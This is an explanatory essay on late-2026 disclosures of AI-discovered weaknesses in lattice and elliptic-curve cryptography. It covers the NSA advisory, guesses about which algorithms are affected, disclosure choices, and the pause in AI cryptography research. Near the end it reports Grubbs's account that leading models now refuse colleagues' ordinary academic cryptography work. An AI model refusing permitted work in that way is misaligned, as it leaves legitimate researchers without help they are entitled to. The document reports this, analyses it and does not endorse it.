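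Aaronson (2026) first wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum, when he had only the paper's title to go on. After the paper appeared, he added that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the attack's dependence on k, as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for Trail of Bits, the firm that forged Google's proof, says that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

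### The companion papers and the review

Anthropic published three other papers with the attack. According to CIRG, these papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Theoretical support for a cipher is often a proof that anyone who broke it could also solve an older problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve quickly.

The group also counted a failed search as evidence. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, with either a quantum or an ordinary computer. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of weaknesses the search would have found. Suppose there was a 10% chance that an unstructured system had a hidden weakness. If the search would have found half of all such weaknesses, its failure lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would have found only one in 20, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. The same research did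 find a new attack on structured lattices, so the search wasn't weak, but outsiders can't estimate what share it would have found. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Two weeks is far too short to replace a standard, and no flaw needed urgent repair. The delay was useful because it allowed CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, to publish a cost estimate on the same day as the attack.

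The group's main advice was to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace. Without this advice, a company that reads that AI has found a hole in post-quantum encryption might well postpone adopting it. The group also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes built on different mathematics, and having more standards to choose from. The US standards agency, NIST, has already picked a backup called HQC, which doesn't use lattices. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their move to them.

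Publishing was easy to defend because it gave attackers nothing they could use and gave NIST a good reason to develop alternatives. The main risk is that someone uses the paper to develop a better attack. CIRG expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will ever work against the keys people use. If they do, defenders will at least have been able to follow the work as it happened.

### What the agencies and companies have confirmed

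On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move. A cryptographer told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

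Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software update can remove them only by changing the algorithm. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

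The companies said they had promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models, including those they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

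On 3 December, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery, and they too saw no immediate threat. Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms or said how much weaker they are. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weakness.

### Guesses about elliptic curves and RSA

Most of the guesses are based on one sentence in the NSA's guidance, which lists algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic software for the programming language Go, explains how he interpreted that sentence within hours of the guidance's release. The list includes every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it covers the 256-bit curves that protect most web traffic. It also includes another type of cryptography that mostly relies on groups of about 256 bits. RSA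 is not on the list, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

From this he inferred that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", that RSA might be fine for now, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A quantum attack would hardly be urgent unless somebody had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress.

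The inference is plausible, but the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean the agency judged it insecure (Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). None of the listed algorithms had approval for national security systems anyway (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

Two other clues come from people who may have inside information. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had heard from "a reliable source" that a common 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince later retreated to telling people to follow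 the NSA's guidelines. Those guidelines still allow RSA, which the computer scientist Steve Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), reads as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. So there is a decent case that 256-bit curves are weaker than people thought, and much less reason to think RSA is, though both remain guesses.

Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a system broken if any attack beats the best one previously known, even if the new attack is still hopeless in practice. The next table assumes a computer that makes a billion billion attempts per second. Only the first row describes a known attack.

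| Target | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit curve, best published attack | 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| 256-bit curve, imaginary better attack | 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 256-bit curve, imaginary much better attack | 2^80 | 14 days |
| 384-bit curve, same much better attack | 2^120 | 42 billion years |

Cryptographers would say that either hypothetical attack breaks a 256-bit curve, but only one would let anyone read a message. The last row shows how an attack could make 256-bit curves unsafe and still leave P-384 usable.

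### Who could use the results, and for what

Nobody can use the lattice attack today, so it gives criminals, rival governments and the NSA no new capabilities. Bellovin said it has little practical relevance without an impossibly large quantum computer.

A small group of people could already use the undisclosed weaknesses. It includes staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who have access, US government officials, and possibly some people who learned enough from briefings. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A method may fit on a few pages, which would make it even easier to steal than a precomputed table.

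If the guess about elliptic curves is right, a user with a practical attack could read traffic that somebody recorded years ago. They could also forge signatures, and so impersonate a bank's website or pass off malicious software as a genuine update. How many people could do this would depend on the cost. Valsorda notes that a threat can be immediate without being widespread, if only a few organisations can afford the computing. That is consistent with the agencies' wording, and those few would include rich governments.

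What these findings newly enable the NSA to do depends on what it already knew. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA did already know of them, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it no new ability, and its secrecy had left everyone else exposed.

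### How quickly defenders can move

Defenders have no deadline for responding to the lattice attack. They can choose larger versions of the standards now and switch to something else if the attack improves.

The undisclosed weaknesses are more pressing, and some of the work of responding to them can be quick. A browser and a website can start using a new method of exchanging keys once both have software that supports it. The most widely available one is a hybrid that combines a 256-bit elliptic curve with ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both, so ML-KEM still protects the conversation if the curve turns out to be weak. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now accepts this one, which Valsorda takes as a sign that the agency is in a hurry. The lattice papers slightly reduce long-term confidence in the hybrid, but an attack that needs more than 2^1,000 operations is no reason to avoid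 it.

Signatures take longer to replace. A device that trusts ten signing keys will accept a forgery made with any one of them, so replacing nine doesn't make it safe. Some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be changed during the equipment's lifetime.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Google had recommended 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*), and US federal agencies have until 2035 to finish with their less important systems. The two AI companies know what the weaknesses are, so their own deadlines are better evidence of how serious the problem is than their public reassurance. But they have more money and engineers than most organisations, so a hospital or a water company can't simply copy their schedule.

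### What the announcements gave away

Part of the lattice result leaked before publication through a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a text that nobody can turn back into the text. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted the hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches, and Michael DeBono used the AI models Gemini and Fable to help guess titles until one did. Aaronson says the title was fairly self-explanatory to cryptographers, since it named the type of attack, its speed and the lattices it applied to. Hoskinson could have prevented the leak by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

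The leak did little harm, because the attack was useless and Anthropic was about to publish it anyway. A leak of the undisclosed weaknesses would have mattered much more.

A capable rival learned from the December announcements that weaknesses exist, that they are in the mathematics rather than in somebody's software, and that AI models at two companies had found them in recent months. As Google discovered with its quantum circuits, knowing that a solution exists encourages others to look for it. The rival may also have learned where to look from the NSA's list. If it would otherwise have divided its computers equally among ten kinds of encryption, narrowing the search to two lets it use five times as much computing power on each.

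Anthropic and OpenAI probably withheld the exact dates for a similar reason. A rival could use a date to work out which model made the discovery and roughly how long it took, then compare that model with its own.

The NSA had a harder time keeping quiet about the algorithms, because many organisations can't switch to post-quantum encryption immediately. It had to say which older algorithms they could rely on in the meantime, and a careful reader can infer from this which ones the agency still trusts. If every organisation could switch immediately, the agency could have told them all to do so without revealing anything about the weakness.

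### Urgent advice without reasons

Soghoian's main complaint is that the public has been told too little. NIST named no algorithms, and its expression of confidence seems to cover only the lattice papers. As he understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. He fears that organisations will rush an upgrade that needs years of planning and testing, and so take down important systems. Tsai quotes a report that some bitcoin holders acted within hours of the warning, moving 50 bitcoins to newer types of address from each of four wallets untouched since the currency's first year.

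The usual reply is that the advice is the same whatever the reason for the warnings. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the warnings and described the switch as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

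This is a good answer for someone who doubts whether to upgrade at all, but it doesn't help someone decide what to upgrade first. A hospital with some systems on RSA and others on P-256 should probably start with P-256 if Valsorda is right, but it would be relying on a blog post. Users also need to keep data secret for different lengths of time. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much care who can read his Amazon purchases by then.

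The agencies could probably have named the affected algorithms and given a rough cost of attack without describing the method. Specialists inferred the likely algorithms on the day of the announcement, and a rival government could have too, so the vagueness mostly left ordinary organisations unsure what was affected. If Valsorda's inference is wrong, the agencies had even more reason to name the algorithms, because people are now planning upgrades based on it.

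### One government learns first

Anthropic gave drafts of the lattice papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI let the US government help decide who else would learn about the undisclosed weaknesses, what they would learn, and when.

There are good reasons to tell a government first. It can warn the owners of critical systems and bring together companies that would not otherwise share their plans. Telling fewer people also reduces the chance of a leak, as the episode with the hash shows. In this case, according to Axios, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

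But the NSA breaks encryption as well as protecting it, so the companies gave a powerful attack to an organisation that may want to use it. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. The public warning doesn't settle this concern, because the agency can urge Americans to upgrade and still use the method on foreign traffic it has recorded. People in other countries rely on the same algorithms, but their governments had no public guarantee of early notice. British officials knew enough to confirm the discovery a day after the announcement, but it isn't clear who else knew.

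The companies could have reduced this problem by also briefing an independent international panel that had agreed to publish a list of the affected algorithms by a fixed date. CIRG had just shown that such a review can produce a useful estimate in two weeks, but also that secrets leak when many people hear them.

### Pausing the research

By 4 December the debate had shifted from what to disclose to whether the research should continue. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from that day that the NSA had asked the leading companies to pause their work on breaking encryption and to limit any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Mowshowitz cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paused.

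The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, accepts the need for careful disclosure but objects to slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, and that stopping legitimate researchers will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article approvingly in their joint statement, which seems odd given the reports of a pause.

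Her argument is strongest when rivals do their own research and weaker when a rival would steal the result, as this invented example of a six-month pause illustrates.

| How the rival gets the attack | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research | US company finds it in month 3, rival in month 12 | US company finds it in month 9, rival in month 12 |
| Theft two months after the discovery | US company finds it in month 3, rival has it in month 5 | US company finds it in month 9, rival has it in month 11 |

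If the rival does its own research, the pause cuts the defenders' warning from nine months to three and does not delay the rival. If the rival depends on theft, the pause leaves the warning at two months but delays the attack by six, by which time more systems will have moved to new encryption. A pause therefore makes sense only if theft is the bigger danger and defenders use the time. OpenAI told its researchers to stop, which Schneier thought would help "for a few months", until open models caught up.

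Better security at the companies would reduce the risk of theft without reducing the warning. If officials believe the companies can't yet keep such secrets, a short pause while they improve is reasonable, but an indefinite one is much harder to justify.

Restrictions on customers can also hinder useful research. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but reports that leading models already refuse to help with colleagues' ordinary academic work, including some they would readily have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic announced broad new restrictions on using its models for cryptography while he was writing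 his essay, dated 8 December. He fears that such rules could give the NSA the control over independent cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century.

Anthropic and OpenAI already give vetted security professionals fuller access to models with hacking skills, and they could do the same for cryptographers. A professor with many published attacks would be easier to approve than a student with a new idea and no publications, or a researcher in a country that the US government distrusts. The US government has a say in each application for Anthropic's highest tier of hacking access. If the NSA had a similar say over cryptographers' applications, it could influence who gets to test the encryption it recommends.
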